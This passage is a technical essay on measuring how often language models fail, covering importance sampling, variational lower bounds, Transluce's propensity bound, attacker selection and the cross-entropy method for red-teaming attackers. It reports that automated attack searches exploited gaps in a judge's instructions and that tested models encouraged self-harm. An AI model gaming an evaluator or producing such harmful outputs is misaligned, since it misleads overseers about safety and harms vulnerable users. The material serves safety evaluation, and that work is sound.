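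Estimation needs a different attacker, even if Yin and colleagues are right about discovery. With only an entropy bonus, the attacker's optimal distribution is proportional to exp(r(x)/β), which gives all equally successful prompts the same probability. The attacker is then no more likely to generate a failing prompt that users send with probability 10⁻²⁰ than an equally successful one that they send with probability 10⁻⁶⁰. Since implausible prompts vastly outnumber plausible ones, almost all of the failures it finds would have negligible weight in the estimate. This makes it a poor attacker for estimating how often ordinary users will encounter a failure, though it hardly matters for prompt injection, where a malicious author picks whatever text works.

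An evaluator can serve both aims by running a discovery attacker without a penalty, training a second attacker to imitate its more plausible successes, and then continuing to train the second attacker with a KL penalty toward p. The starting point and the reference don't have to be the same model, although published attackers often use one model for both. Starting from known failures gives the second attacker successes to learn from, and the penalty pulls it back toward prompts that users would send. To cover failures that this process loses, the evaluator can draw some of the prompts from the discovery attacker or from p, and compute each weight from the prompt's probability under the whole mixture.

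## Lower bounds from attacker training

Even an attacker that is far from ideal gives a lower bound on the failure probability μ. The bound uses only the attacker's success rate and the weights of its successful prompts.

Let q(S) be the attack success rate and q_S the attacker's distribution restricted to its successes. For a failing prompt, p(x) = μ p_S(x) and q(x) = q(S) q_S(x), so the logarithm of the weight is

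ln(p(x)/q(x)) = ln μ − ln q(S) − ln(q_S(x)/p_S(x)).

Averaging over the attacker's successes turns the last term into a KL divergence. After rearranging,

ln μ = ln q(S) + E[ln(p(x)/q(x))] + KL(q_S‖p_S),

where E is the average over q_S. We can estimate the first two terms from the attacker's own prompts. The third is unknown but never negative, so the first two together are a lower bound on ln μ. Statisticians call this a *variational* bound because one can vary q to tighten it. With random responses, the same derivation works for pairs of a prompt and a response.

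Take the earlier target, whose failures are half insults and half leaks, and let μ be 10⁻⁶. The 90/10 attacker, with 90% insults and 10% leaks among its successes, now succeeds with only half of its prompts, but still matches users' relative frequencies within each kind. Each insult prompt then has a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁷/0.45 ≈ 1.11 × 10⁻⁶ and each leak prompt a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁷/0.05 = 10⁻⁵. The bound is

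ln 0.5 + 0.9 ln(1.11 × 10⁻⁶) + 0.1 ln(10⁻⁵) ≈ −14.18,

so μ is at least 6.9 × 10⁻⁷. The true ln μ is −13.82, so the gap equals this attacker's reverse divergence of 0.37 nats.

An attacker that never caused a leak would still give a bound of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Unusual wording can lower the bound by far more than this factor of two, because the divergence adds up over tokens. If the attacker finds both kinds in the right proportions but phrases them differently from users, adding 0.5 nats of divergence per token, a thirty-token prompt adds 15 nats and the bound drops to 3 × 10⁻¹³.

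A few very unlikely prompts can also make the bound useless. A success with p(x) = 0 makes the bound minus infinity, but adds zero to the importance sampling estimate. The evaluator can leave such prompts out, because any subset of the failures has a probability of at most μ. If half of the successes have weights near 10⁻⁶ and the rest near 10⁻¹⁶, dropping the lower-weight half lowers ln q(S) by 0.7 and raises the average log-weight by 11.5. The evaluator has to fix the rule for dropping prompts before drawing the sample.

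### Bounds from the training objective

The KL-regularized objective J(q) also gives a lower bound. Since J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q‖q*) and KL divergence is never negative, J(q)/β is at most ln Z. If the reward is ln f(x), β is 1 and the KL penalty is measured relative to p, then Z = μ and J(q) is a lower bound on ln μ. Li and colleagues get this objective by setting both of their regularization weights to 1, with the target model's distribution as p.

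With a reward of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, Z is at most 1 + μ(e^(1/β) − 1), which gives

μ ≥ (e^(J/β) − 1)/(e^(1/β) − 1).

J is the attacker's success rate minus β times its KL divergence from p. For example, J = 0.0294 at β = 0.0724 implies that the failure probability μ under p is at least 5 × 10⁻⁷. The inequality holds for any β, including values not used in training, so an evaluator who knows the success rate and the divergence can try several values and keep the largest bound. If the training penalty measures divergence from a different model, the bound applies to the failure probability under that model instead.

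### Averaging several weights

A tighter bound averages the weights of K successes before taking the logarithm:

L_K = ln q(S) + E[ln((w₁ + … + w_K)/K)].

Xun and colleagues use a score of this kind and credit it to a 2016 paper by Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov on importance weighted autoencoders. With K = 1 it is the bound above. It stays below ln μ for every K because the logarithm is concave, so the expected logarithm of an average is at most the logarithm of its expected value. As K grows, the average weight varies less and the gap between the score and ln μ shrinks. For large K the gap is roughly V/(2K), where V is the variance of the successes' weights divided by the square of their mean.

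The table gives the bound on μ for three attackers, all with the true μ at 10⁻⁶.

| Successes averaged (K) | 10% of successes are leaks | 0.1% are leaks | None are leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | 10.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

The last column never approaches μ because that attacker doesn't meet the support condition. In the middle column, the bound hardly moves at first, since ten successes almost never include a leak. An evaluator who stopped there could easily think the bound had converged.

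### What a single run guarantees

These bounds hold for expected values, so an estimate from a single run can exceed the true value. With the 90/10 attacker, three or more of ten successes are leaks in 7% of runs. The average log-weight is then high enough to push the estimated lower bound above μ, even if the success rate is known exactly.

A single run gives a lower bound on μ without any assumptions about the weights. The importance sampling estimate μ̂ is never negative, and its expected value is at most μ. By Markov's inequality, μ̂ therefore reaches 20μ in at most 5% of runs, so μ is at least μ̂/20 with 95% confidence. The factor of 20 stays the same however many prompts the attacker writes.

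A tighter bound requires one error margin for the success rate and another for the average log-weight. Suppose the 90/10 attacker writes 1,000 prompts and gets 500 successes, 50 of them leaks. If each margin has a 2.5% chance of error, the success rate is at least 46.9% and the sample's average log-weight is at most 0.058 too high. Combining these gives a 95% lower bound of 6.1 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁸ from Markov's inequality. The second margin assumes that the average of 500 log-weights is close to normally distributed. This assumption is safer for log-weights than for the weights themselves, because a weight a thousand times larger than the rest is only 6.9 higher on the log scale. But if the attacker has a rare kind of success with an extremely low weight, the sample may miss it, which would make the margin too small.

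Both statements also assume that the evaluator chose the attacker before drawing the prompts. Someone who computes bounds for 100 versions of an attacker and reports the highest has probably picked one whose bound came out high by chance. The simplest solution is to draw new prompts from the chosen version. Otherwise, the evaluator can divide the permitted error by 100, which turns the bound μ̂/20 into μ̂/2,000.

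### Transluce's propensity bound

In June 2025, Transluce published *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, which introduced the propensity bound, or PRBO. It applies the variational bound to the target's responses. As Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, describe it, the responses come from a modified target that shows the behavior more readily, and PRBO corrects the judge's score for how likely each response is under the original target. For a single prompt x, the underlying inequality is

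ln Σ p(y | x) exp(s(x, y)) ≥ E[s(x, y) + ln(p(y | x)/q(y | x))].

Here p(y | x) and q(y | x) are the probabilities of response y under the original and modified targets, and E is the average over responses from the modified target. The score s is zero if the response fully shows the behavior and negative otherwise.

Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's recruiting page, *3b1b Talent*, describes PRBO as a lower bound on "how often and how much" a model's responses meet a plain-language criterion. A single PRBO value doesn't distinguish frequency from degree. It can be −3 if 5% of responses show the behavior fully and the rest not at all, or if every response shows it partly and scores −3. Inferring a frequency requires an upper limit on the score of a non-failing response. If that limit is −10, a PRBO of −3 means that at least about 5% of responses are failures, while a PRBO of −12 gives no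 information about their frequency.

PRBO also gives an attacker a training signal when failures are too rare to appear in ordinary sampling. Transluce used it to guide reinforcement learning agents that wrote realistic prompts for Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The agents found previously unknown behaviors, including models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

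This is a serious finding about the models, but PRBO only bounds what happens after a given prompt, and μ also depends on how often users send it. If ℓ(x) is a lower bound on ln f(x), obtained from PRBO or in some other way, then

ln μ ≥ E[ℓ(x) + ln(p(x)/q(x))],

averaged over the attacker's prompts. With an average ℓ of −3 and an average log-weight of −25, the bound on μ is about 7 × 10⁻¹³. If the attacker wrote more typical prompts and the average log-weight rose to −12, it would be 3 × 10⁻⁷.

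### Rates in WeirdChat

Transluce's later catalog, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), also gives rates for particular prompts. It contains over 1,300 behavior patterns and 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. The behaviors range from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm, and a single user message is enough to cause each one. One search method used access to the model's internals to evolve prompts toward a behavior, and another generated and tested a large number of prompts. Chowdhury and colleagues then grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many new responses to estimate how often each behavior occurs. The rates range from 1% to nearly every response.

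Plain sampling works well at such rates, so no bound is needed. But these are estimates of f(x) for prompts that a search selected, and they don't measure how common the prompts are. If a pattern has a failure rate of 50% and one user message in ten million fits it, the pattern adds 5 × 10⁻⁸ to μ, provided that users' versions of the prompt fail as often as the ones in the catalog. Summing these contributions over non-overlapping patterns would give a lower bound on μ for that model. WeirdChat supplies the failure rates, and a developer with conversation logs could estimate how often user messages fit each pattern. The catalog's own ranking is based on a language model's ratings of how surprising or dangerous the entries are, not on their frequency.

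### Choosing between attackers

The attacker with the highest bound has the lowest reverse divergence from the failure posterior, because ln μ is the same for every attacker tested on the same target. An evaluator can therefore rank attackers without knowing μ. Xun and colleagues credit Transluce's 2025 report with a selection score of this kind, which they call JC. If an attacker has h successes in m draws, its JC score is ln(h/m) plus the average log-weight of the successes.

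With few draws, the highest score often goes to a candidate that got lucky. EB-JC, which Xun and colleagues credit to the full WeirdChat report, uses a method called empirical Bayes to pull each candidate's average toward the average of all candidates:

adjusted average = (h × own average + κ × overall average)/(h + κ).

The constant κ is the typical variance of the log-weights within a candidate, divided by the variance of the averages between candidates. Each candidate's average is therefore pulled more strongly toward the overall average when the log-weights are noisy or the candidates are similar. For example, suppose κ is 4 and the overall average is −12. Candidate A has 3 successes in 16 draws with an average log-weight of −6, and candidate B has 12 successes in 16 draws with an average of −8. JC scores A higher, at −7.7 against −8.3 for B. EB-JC adjusts the averages to −9.4 for A and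 −9.0 for B, and scores B higher, at −9.3 against −11.1 for A.

Xun and colleagues used EB-JC to choose between system prompts, the instructions placed before a user's message, and it picked better ones than the three other signals in their main comparison. They wanted the probability that the target's response to one fixed message shows a certain behavior, so here too the score doesn't measure how often users send that message. EB-JC isn't a lower bound either, because the adjustment raises the scores of candidates with below-average log-weights. An evaluator who wants a bound should use EB-JC to pick the attacker and then compute the ordinary bound from new samples.

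### High and low bounds

A high lower bound shows a problem if the reference distribution is realistic and the judge is right. The judge is less likely to be right about an attacker's successes, because attackers are good at finding its mistakes. Chowdhury and colleagues report that automated search often exploits gaps in the judge's instructions, and that an early version of their self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. They had people check what the search found and revised the instructions until the judge consistently agreed with these reviewers. An evaluator can check a bound in a similar way by having people review a random sample of the successes and computing the bound from the confirmed failures alone.

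A low bound is not evidence of safety, because it may be low either because failures are rare or because the attacker is poor, and we can't determine which from the bound alone. A test by Xun and colleagues shows how much a poor attacker can lower the bound. A small model used a particular swear word in about 5.6 of every 100,000 replies to a question about a slang phrase. They built several samplers to produce such replies more often and measured each sampler's reverse divergence, from which the bound can be calculated.

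| Sampler | Reverse divergence (nats) | Lower bound on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on real examples | 4.3 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| System prompt chosen by EB-JC | 25.2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Steered through internal activations | 47.3 | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ |

All three bounds are correct, but the second is about 90 billion times too low. An evaluator who took it for an estimate would conclude that the behavior never happens. Fine-tuning gave a much tighter bound, but it needed real examples of the behavior, which are hard to collect when the behavior is rare.

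Failing to provoke a behavior on demand is weak evidence that it won't occur unprompted. Xun and colleagues also tested two WeirdChat behaviors that the same small model showed unprompted in more than one in 5,000 responses. For one of them, encouraging suicide, directly instructing the model to do it never raised the rate to the 10% they required of a sampler.

For the same reason, lower bounds can't show that one model is safer than another. If the bound is 10⁻⁵ for one version of a model and 10⁻⁸ for the next, developers may have fixed the failures, or the attacker may have learned less.

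An upper bound requires failing prompts drawn from p_S instead of from the attacker. Averaging their log-weights gives

ln q(S) + E[ln(p(x)/q(x))] = ln μ + KL(p_S‖q_S),

which is never below ln μ. For the 90/10 attacker, this puts μ at no more than 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. But the failing prompts have to be a representative sample of what users encounter, which plain sampling can't supply cheaply when μ is small. User complaints would be cheaper to collect, but people don't report all kinds of failure equally often, and the result might then not be an upper bound at all.

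## Cross-entropy adaptation

The cross-entropy method trains an attacker by imitation instead of reward. The attacker writes a batch of prompts, the evaluator keeps the ones that caused failures, and the attacker learns to write more prompts like them. Each of these prompts counts in proportion to how often users would send it. Reuven Rubinstein developed the method in the 1990s to simulate rare events, and engineers still use it in reliability analysis.

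One round has four steps:

1. Draw n prompts from the current attacker, qₜ. In the first round this is usually p itself.
2. Send them to the target and mark the failures.
3. Give each failing prompt x the weight p(x)/qₜ(x).
4. Refit the attacker so that the weighted sum of the failing prompts' log-probabilities is as high as possible. Statisticians call this weighted maximum likelihood.

After several rounds, the evaluator draws a final sample and computes the usual importance sampling estimate.

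If the attacker fills the slots of a template independently, the refit sets the probability of each value to its share of the failing prompts' total weight. Suppose a topic slot has 1,000 equally likely topics, one prompt in 1,000 causes a failure, and 60% of the failures are about taxes. A first batch of 10,000 prompts from p contains about ten failures, six of them about taxes, so the refit would raise the probability of taxes from 0.1% to 60%. If the evaluator moves only halfway, to 30%, the second batch contains about 1,800 failures about taxes and three about other topics. Counting these failures equally would raise the probability of taxes to 99.8%. But each tax failure has a weight of 0.0033 and each of the others 1.43, so taxes again get about 60% of the total weight.

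The refit moves the attacker toward the failure posterior, p_S. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, give the standard derivation, which starts from the forward divergence:

KL(p_S‖q) = Σ p_S(x) ln p_S(x) − Σ p_S(x) ln q(x).

Only the part with the minus sign depends on q. It is called the *cross-entropy*, and minimizing it means maximizing Σ p_S(x) ln q(x). Since p_S(x) = p(x)f(x)/μ, this sum equals

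(1/μ) Σ p(x) f(x) ln q(x).

The unknown μ only rescales the sum, so we can drop it without changing the best q. Replacing the sum over all prompts by a weighted average over the current attacker's prompts gives

(1/n) Σ yᵢ (p(xᵢ)/qₜ(xᵢ)) ln q(xᵢ),

which is what step 4 maximizes. (With random responses, this aims at the failure posterior and leaves out the √f correction.)

### Two clusters of failures

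The direction of the divergence matters most when the attacker can't match p_S exactly. Suppose a template has a language slot and a subject slot, each with 100 equally likely values, and the target fails on only two of the 10,000 prompts (a legal question in Welsh and a medical question in Thai), so μ = 2 × 10⁻⁴. The attacker must choose the language and the subject independently, so it can't write both failing prompts without also writing Welsh medical questions and Thai legal ones.

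The forward divergence is lowest when the attacker splits each slot evenly between the two values that occur in failures. It then generates four prompts equally often, two of which cause failures. Each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁴/0.25, so the estimate is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is the true failure probability.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty favors a different attacker. At β = 0.05, the even split has a penalized reward of 0.5 − 0.05 × ln(0.25/10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.11, while an attacker that only asks legal questions in Welsh has one of 1 − 0.05 × ln(1/10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.54. Training would therefore settle on one of the two failures. The attacker's success rate would be near 100%, but the estimate would be half the true μ. The best attacker of this kind would still ask the Thai medical question, but only about four times in 10¹⁸ prompts.

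This happens partly because the slots are independent. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the exact optimum under a KL penalty gives nonzero probability to every option that has nonzero probability under the reference. An attacker that could choose language and subject jointly would do best by writing both failing prompts equally often. As before, though, it would earn only 0.03 more than an attacker that wrote just one of them.

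The forward divergence is also hard to minimize in practice. *Beyond Mode Collapse* notes that doing so requires samples from the distribution to be matched, which aren't available. The cross-entropy method instead uses weighted samples from the current attacker, which can only represent failures that appear in the batch. If the batch contains no Thai medical questions, the sum has no term for them, and the refit removes them from the attacker altogether.

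Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, ran into this problem when training language models to produce rare outputs. They tried a forward penalty computed on samples from the original model, but these contained almost no rare events, and the penalty did not stop the trained model from concentrating on a few of them. They chose instead a reverse penalty computed on the trained model's own samples. They also tested a forward penalty on those samples, comparing the two models' next-token probabilities at each step. The two directions gave similar estimates, 0.98 and 0.94 times the true probability, so in that test the direction mattered less than having samples that contained the event.

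### When nothing fails

If a batch contains no failures, there is nothing to fit and the attacker does not change. The method therefore stalls at the start when failures are rare, as reinforcement learning does. A single failure helps little, because an exact refit would produce an attacker that writes only that prompt.

The classic remedy is to start with an easier target. If a score measures how close each case came to failing, the evaluator can fit the attacker to near misses and raise the score threshold each round. In *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (Miller, Corcoran and Schneider, 2021), each round sets a temporary threshold that only a fixed share of the samples exceeds, then refits to those samples with the usual weights. The rounds stop when the temporary threshold reaches the real one. If the share is 10% and every refit works perfectly, exceeding each threshold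 is ten times less likely under p than exceeding the last, so six rounds are enough to reach an event with probability 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 prompts per round, that takes 6,000 queries, while plain sampling needs a million on average to find one failure.

This requires a score that rises before anything fails. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists several for vehicles and aircraft, such as the smallest distance between two planes during a flight. Language model failures often have no such measure. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data. It's clear whether this has happened, but no natural score measures how close the agent came to doing it. The ideal score would be the probability that a failure will occur given the text so far, but before the first token this is the probability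 one is trying to estimate.

A judge that grades harmfulness from 0 to 1 may not solve this, because a well-trained target refuses most bad requests in much the same way. If 95% of the responses score exactly zero, the threshold for the top 10% is also zero, and every prompt passes. A score can also lead the attacker to the wrong failures. If insults build up gradually and data leaks come without warning, a rising threshold will favor insults. Signals from inside the model may be more informative where they are available. Liu and colleagues use a model's internal representations to judge which partial texts are likely to end in the rare event.

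Gao and Karniadakis describe a smoother version of the same idea. They replace the yes-or-no verdict with Φ(−g(x)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and g(x) is a score that is zero or negative exactly when the system fails. With σ = 1, a near miss at g = 1 counts as 0.16 of a failure, and with σ = 0.5 it counts as 0.02. The algorithm lowers σ as fast as it can without making the weights too uneven. Every sample contributes to the refit, while a hard threshold would discard most of them. The method still needs a numerical score.

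Gao and Karniadakis also make the attacker more flexible. They fit a mixture of up to 20 distributions, so that different components can cover different kinds of failure, and a penalty removes unneeded components. Another component has heavy tails, so it often samples far from the known failures. Its share starts large and shrinks over the rounds.

Smoothing can also mean mixing the refitted attacker with the previous one, as in the tax example, rather than replacing the previous one outright. This keeps one chance failure from dominating the update and preserves some probability for values that haven't produced a failure yet. It doesn't help if no batch contains a failure.

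### Learning from weaker versions

If the final system almost never fails, an earlier version may fail often enough to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested this on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. They decided against the cross-entropy method because each episode was scored only as a failure or not, and fitting a good sampling distribution to the final agent's own falls would have taken far more than 300,000 further episodes.

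Instead, Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on the falls and crashes that occurred during the agent's training. The network predicted the chance of failure from the starting situation and the stage of training. To test the final agent, they drew situations from p and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of the predicted chance. The importance weight then depends only on the prediction and a constant, which can be estimated from extra draws that take little compute. This approach needs samples from p but not their probabilities, so in a language model test p could be a log of real conversations. However, it can only select from prompts that p produces.

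In the median case, the method found a failure with 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The reduction was much smaller for estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three in 95% of runs. This took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car (14 times fewer) and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid (34 times fewer). To estimate μ, the method has to sample all the important weak spots, not just find one.

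The method depends on weaker versions of the agent failing in related ways, but they don't need to fail equally often. If an earlier version fails a thousand times as often in every situation, its failures still show which situations are the most dangerous, and the constant factor cancels out of the estimate. However, the particular situations that cause failures may change. Uesato and colleagues also repeated the situations that had caused failures in training, and for one of the humanoids, none of them still caused a fall. With language models, the assumption seems riskiest across safety training, which may remove failures on plainly worded requests but leave those on strange ones. An attacker trained on the earlier version would then concentrate on prompts that the model now refuses.

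### Why the estimate needs fresh samples

The worst way to reuse the prompts that shaped the attacker is to score them all under the final attacker. In the tax example, the first batch came from p, so each of its ten failures should have a weight of 1, which gives an estimate of 10⁻³. Under the refitted attacker, the six tax failures would get weights of 0.0033 and the other four 1.43, and the estimate would drop to 5.7 × 10⁻⁴. The refit raises the probability of the prompts that happened to fail, so their weights are too small. The weights may also vary less than they would in a new sample, which makes the error bars too narrow.

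Weighting each prompt under the attacker that wrote it avoids this bias if the evaluator fixes the number of rounds in advance, but not if they stop when the results look good. Suppose μ is 10⁻⁴ and an evaluator draws batches of 1,000 prompts from p until one contains a failure, then reports the failure rate in that batch. The reported rate will average about 10⁻³, ten times too high. Pooling also adds noise from the early rounds, when the attacker was still close to p.

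A fresh sample from the final attacker has none of these problems, because q was fixed before the evaluator drew any of the sample's prompts. Miller and colleagues note that some users of the method run small rounds to find the failures and then a larger final one. Miller and colleagues compute their own estimates from the last round alone. However, fresh samples can't recover a kind of failure that the attacker has stopped producing.

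### Five-Nines: the method on math problems

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* as the first study to use the cross-entropy method to evaluate language models. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They started from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that current models answer almost perfectly, and turned nine of them into templates with slots for names, objects and numbers. Each template has about 100,000 variants, and p is uniform over them.

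Kim and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each test took a majority vote over K answers to a variant, with K between 4 and 24, and counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied. To make thousands of repeated tests feasible, they generated 16 to 40 answers per variant in advance and drew the votes from these.

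The failures were concentrated on particular values in the templates. In a template about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one example, it correctly set up 84 × 2/7 but gave the answer as 12 instead of 24. In a template about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio had 1 for water, which often led the model to make an irrelevant conversion from cups to teaspoons. For Gemini, 81% of the failures in a template about harvesting fruit involved a field size of 35.

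The attacker kept a separate table of probabilities for each slot and adapted the tables over ten rounds of 500 to 100,000 prompts each. After each round, it moved each table a tenth of the way to the refitted one, or skipped the update if no prompt in the round had caused a failure. After ten updates, at least 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of each slot's original distribution remained. For the final estimate, Kim and colleagues also mixed in p at a share of 10%, 30% or 50%, which caps the importance weights at 10, 3.3 or 2.

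They measured how many more prompts uniform sampling would need for a 99% confidence interval of the same width. These are some of the results with 10% of p:

| Model | Template | Answers per vote (K) | Failure probability | Reduction in prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Fruit harvest | 4 | 0.87% | 1.1 times |
| Gemini | Fruit harvest | 8 | 0.13% | 2.8 times |
| Gemini | Fruit harvest | 16 | 0.095% | 156 times |
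| Gemini | Popcorn | 16 | 2.6% | 1.0 times |
| Qwen | Fruit harvest | 16 | 0.31% | 17 times |
| Qwen | Fish and remoras | 16 | 0.061% | 16 times |
| gpt-oss | Juggling | 24 | 0.034% | 4.5 times |
| gpt-oss | Fish and remoras | 24 | 0.017% | 3.6 times |

The reduction of 156 is an outlier. With the most votes per model and 10% of p, the median reduction over the 17 remaining pairs of model and template is 4.6. More votes generally helped, because they filter out occasional slips and leave the errors a model makes consistently. In the Gemini harvest template, nearly all the remaining failures had the same field size and the same number of fruits per unit of area, apparently because the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong. The attacker therefore only had to find one combination out of 540.

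Having 82% of the failures on one value is only moderately useful. The juggling slot has 31 fractions. If the other 18% of the failures were spread evenly over the remaining 30, no choice of probabilities for that slot could reduce the number of prompts by more than a factor of three. The attacker has to keep writing prompts with the other fractions to measure that 18%, and those prompts rarely fail. In the table, gpt-oss did somewhat better than a factor of three because its failures were also concentrated in other slots.

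Two features of the comparison favor the method. Kim and colleagues treat the adaptation prompts as reusable in the final estimate, so they count only the adaptation prompts or the final sample, whichever is larger. Counting both would at most double the total, still leaving a reduction of at least 78 times in the best case. They also include only settings whose intervals contained the true value in at least 98 of 100 repetitions. They could check this because they had run every variant, but an evaluator who didn't know the true value couldn't.

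Kim and colleagues excluded the more important pairs from the comparison, the ten of 27 combinations of model and template that had no failures among the 100,000 variants with eight votes (one for Qwen, four for gpt-oss and five for Gemini). They gave only an upper bound of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ for these, which assumes that a million draws from the stored answers are independent. The lowest failure probability they estimated was 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, or 17 failures per 100,000 prompts, which is less than four nines of reliability. The study therefore shows that the method can make an estimate more precise when plain sampling already finds some failures, but not that it can find rarer ones. Wrong answers to math problems also have no obvious near misses that the method could start from.

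### When the attacker is a language model

A table of slot probabilities can't write a prompt that doesn't fit the template. Replacing it with a language model removes this limit, and the algorithm stays the same on paper. Since the log-probability of a prompt is a sum over its tokens, the refit becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the failing prompts, except that each prompt's loss is multiplied by its weight:

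loss = −Σ yᵢ wᵢ Σ ln q(xᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ,<ₜ), with wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/qₜ(xᵢ).

Here the inner sum runs over the tokens of prompt i, and the weights stay fixed while the attacker trains.

However, these weights vary widely, because the logarithm of a weight is also a sum over tokens, and small differences between p and qₜ add up. Suppose each token contributes independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. Over four tokens, the standard deviation of the log-weight is 1 nat, and a prompt one standard deviation above the average has about 7 times the weight of a prompt one below. Over 100 tokens, the standard deviation is 5 nats, and the ratio is about 22,000. The attacker may then learn little more from a batch with hundreds of failures than how to repeat one or two of them.

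Importance weights can concentrate on a single output even when the texts are short. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applied ordinary importance sampling to model outputs of up to 48 tokens, with 1,024 samples for each setting. At one setting, the median error over 35 estimates was a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was too low by a factor of 283. In an earlier batch, at a neighboring setting, a single output had supplied 99.1% of the estimate for the same failure, and that output was missing from the batch that produced the low estimate. Refitting a model to the earlier batch with the same weights would have put 99.1% of the total weight on that one text.

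Yang and colleagues tried weighted fine-tuning directly, again on outputs. The rare event was GPT-2 Small producing a particular token at least once in ten tokens. In each of 300 rounds, they drew 128 texts, kept the 15% with the highest average log-probability for that token, and took one weighted training step. For a token with a probability of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, the training made the event only 1.6 times as common. Two rarer tokens, with probabilities of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, each appeared once in 64,000 new samples, too few times to show any increase.

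Leaving out the weights had the opposite result. The model concentrated so strongly on the texts it had already found that the estimates came out far too low. Yang and colleagues had more success when they kept the language model fixed and applied an unweighted version of the cross-entropy method to a vector added to its internal activations or its output scores. This worked at some accuracy levels for ten-token texts but gave no measurable savings at fifty. (Angell and colleagues also use cross-entropy, to select among steered models.)

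Yang and colleagues settled on a method that raises the token's probability directly by following the gradient through the model, rather than by imitating successes. The reverse penalty keeps the model near the original. With this method, the event appeared in 62%, 17% and 31% of samples on the same three tokens. But the method needs a differentiable stand-in for the event, which is easy to write for a token and much harder for a judge's verdict on a response from a closed target.

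A compromise would be to temper the weights during training by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 treats all failures equally, and a power of 1 gives the full cross-entropy update. If one prompt has 22,000 times the weight of another, a power of 0.3 reduces the ratio to about 20. Tempering only changes which attacker training produces, so the final estimate remains unbiased under the usual support condition as long as it uses the full weights.

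No published work seems to have applied the weighted update to a language model that writes prompts. Some red-teaming methods use a similar update without the weights. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, a first attacker collects prompts with high rewards, and the pretrained model then learns from all of them equally. *Active Attacks* (2025) similarly retrains its attacker by maximum likelihood on prompts collected from several earlier attackers. Both methods are meant to produce varied attacks for safety training, and equal weights are reasonable for that purpose.

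When estimating μ, equal weights preserve any bias in the collection. Suppose the earlier 90/10 attacker finds 450 insults and 50 leaks, although users encounter both equally often. An unweighted refit produces another 90/10 attacker, no matter how many times one repeats it. With the weights p/q, each leak counts nine times as much as each insult, and a single refit gives the correct even split. In this example, all prompts of one kind have the same weight. Real prompts of the same kind would differ in wording, and the resulting differences in weight could easily exceed the factor of nine.

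## Unstable weights and missed failures

Training can produce an attacker that hardly ever writes the kind of prompt that causes most of the failures users encounter. If the attacker writes such prompts occasionally, the importance sampling estimate is still unbiased. But almost every run will include none of them and produce an estimate that is too low, usually with small error bars.

### Unbiased but not calibrated

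An unbiased estimator is right on average over many runs. If it is also calibrated, its error bars are accurate, so its 95% intervals contain the true value in 95% of runs. Evaluators often have only one run, so they need calibration, which unbiasedness doesn't guarantee.

In the earlier example with three prompt classes, class A never fails. Class B fails 1% of the time and contributes 10⁻⁵ to μ, and class C fails half of the time and contributes 5 × 10⁻⁵, so μ is 6 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose a new attacker writes A, B and C prompts with probabilities 0.2, 0.799999 and 0.000001. A B prompt then has a weight of 0.00125 and a C prompt has a weight of 100.

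In a run of 10,000 prompts, about 80 B prompts cause failures, and the expected number of C prompts is 0.01. The estimate is therefore about

80 × 0.00125/10,000 = 10⁻⁵,

with a standard error of 11%. The truth is six times higher, more than 40 standard errors away.

About one run in 200 contains a C failure. That single failure adds 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the estimate, which is then about 167 times too high. Over many runs the two errors cancel:

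0.995 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.005 × 0.01001 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵.

The 95% intervals contain μ only in the runs with a C failure, and those intervals are so wide that they also contain zero. This attacker causes failures 133 times as often as ordinary users do, but the estimate from its samples has 83 times the variance of that from plain sampling.

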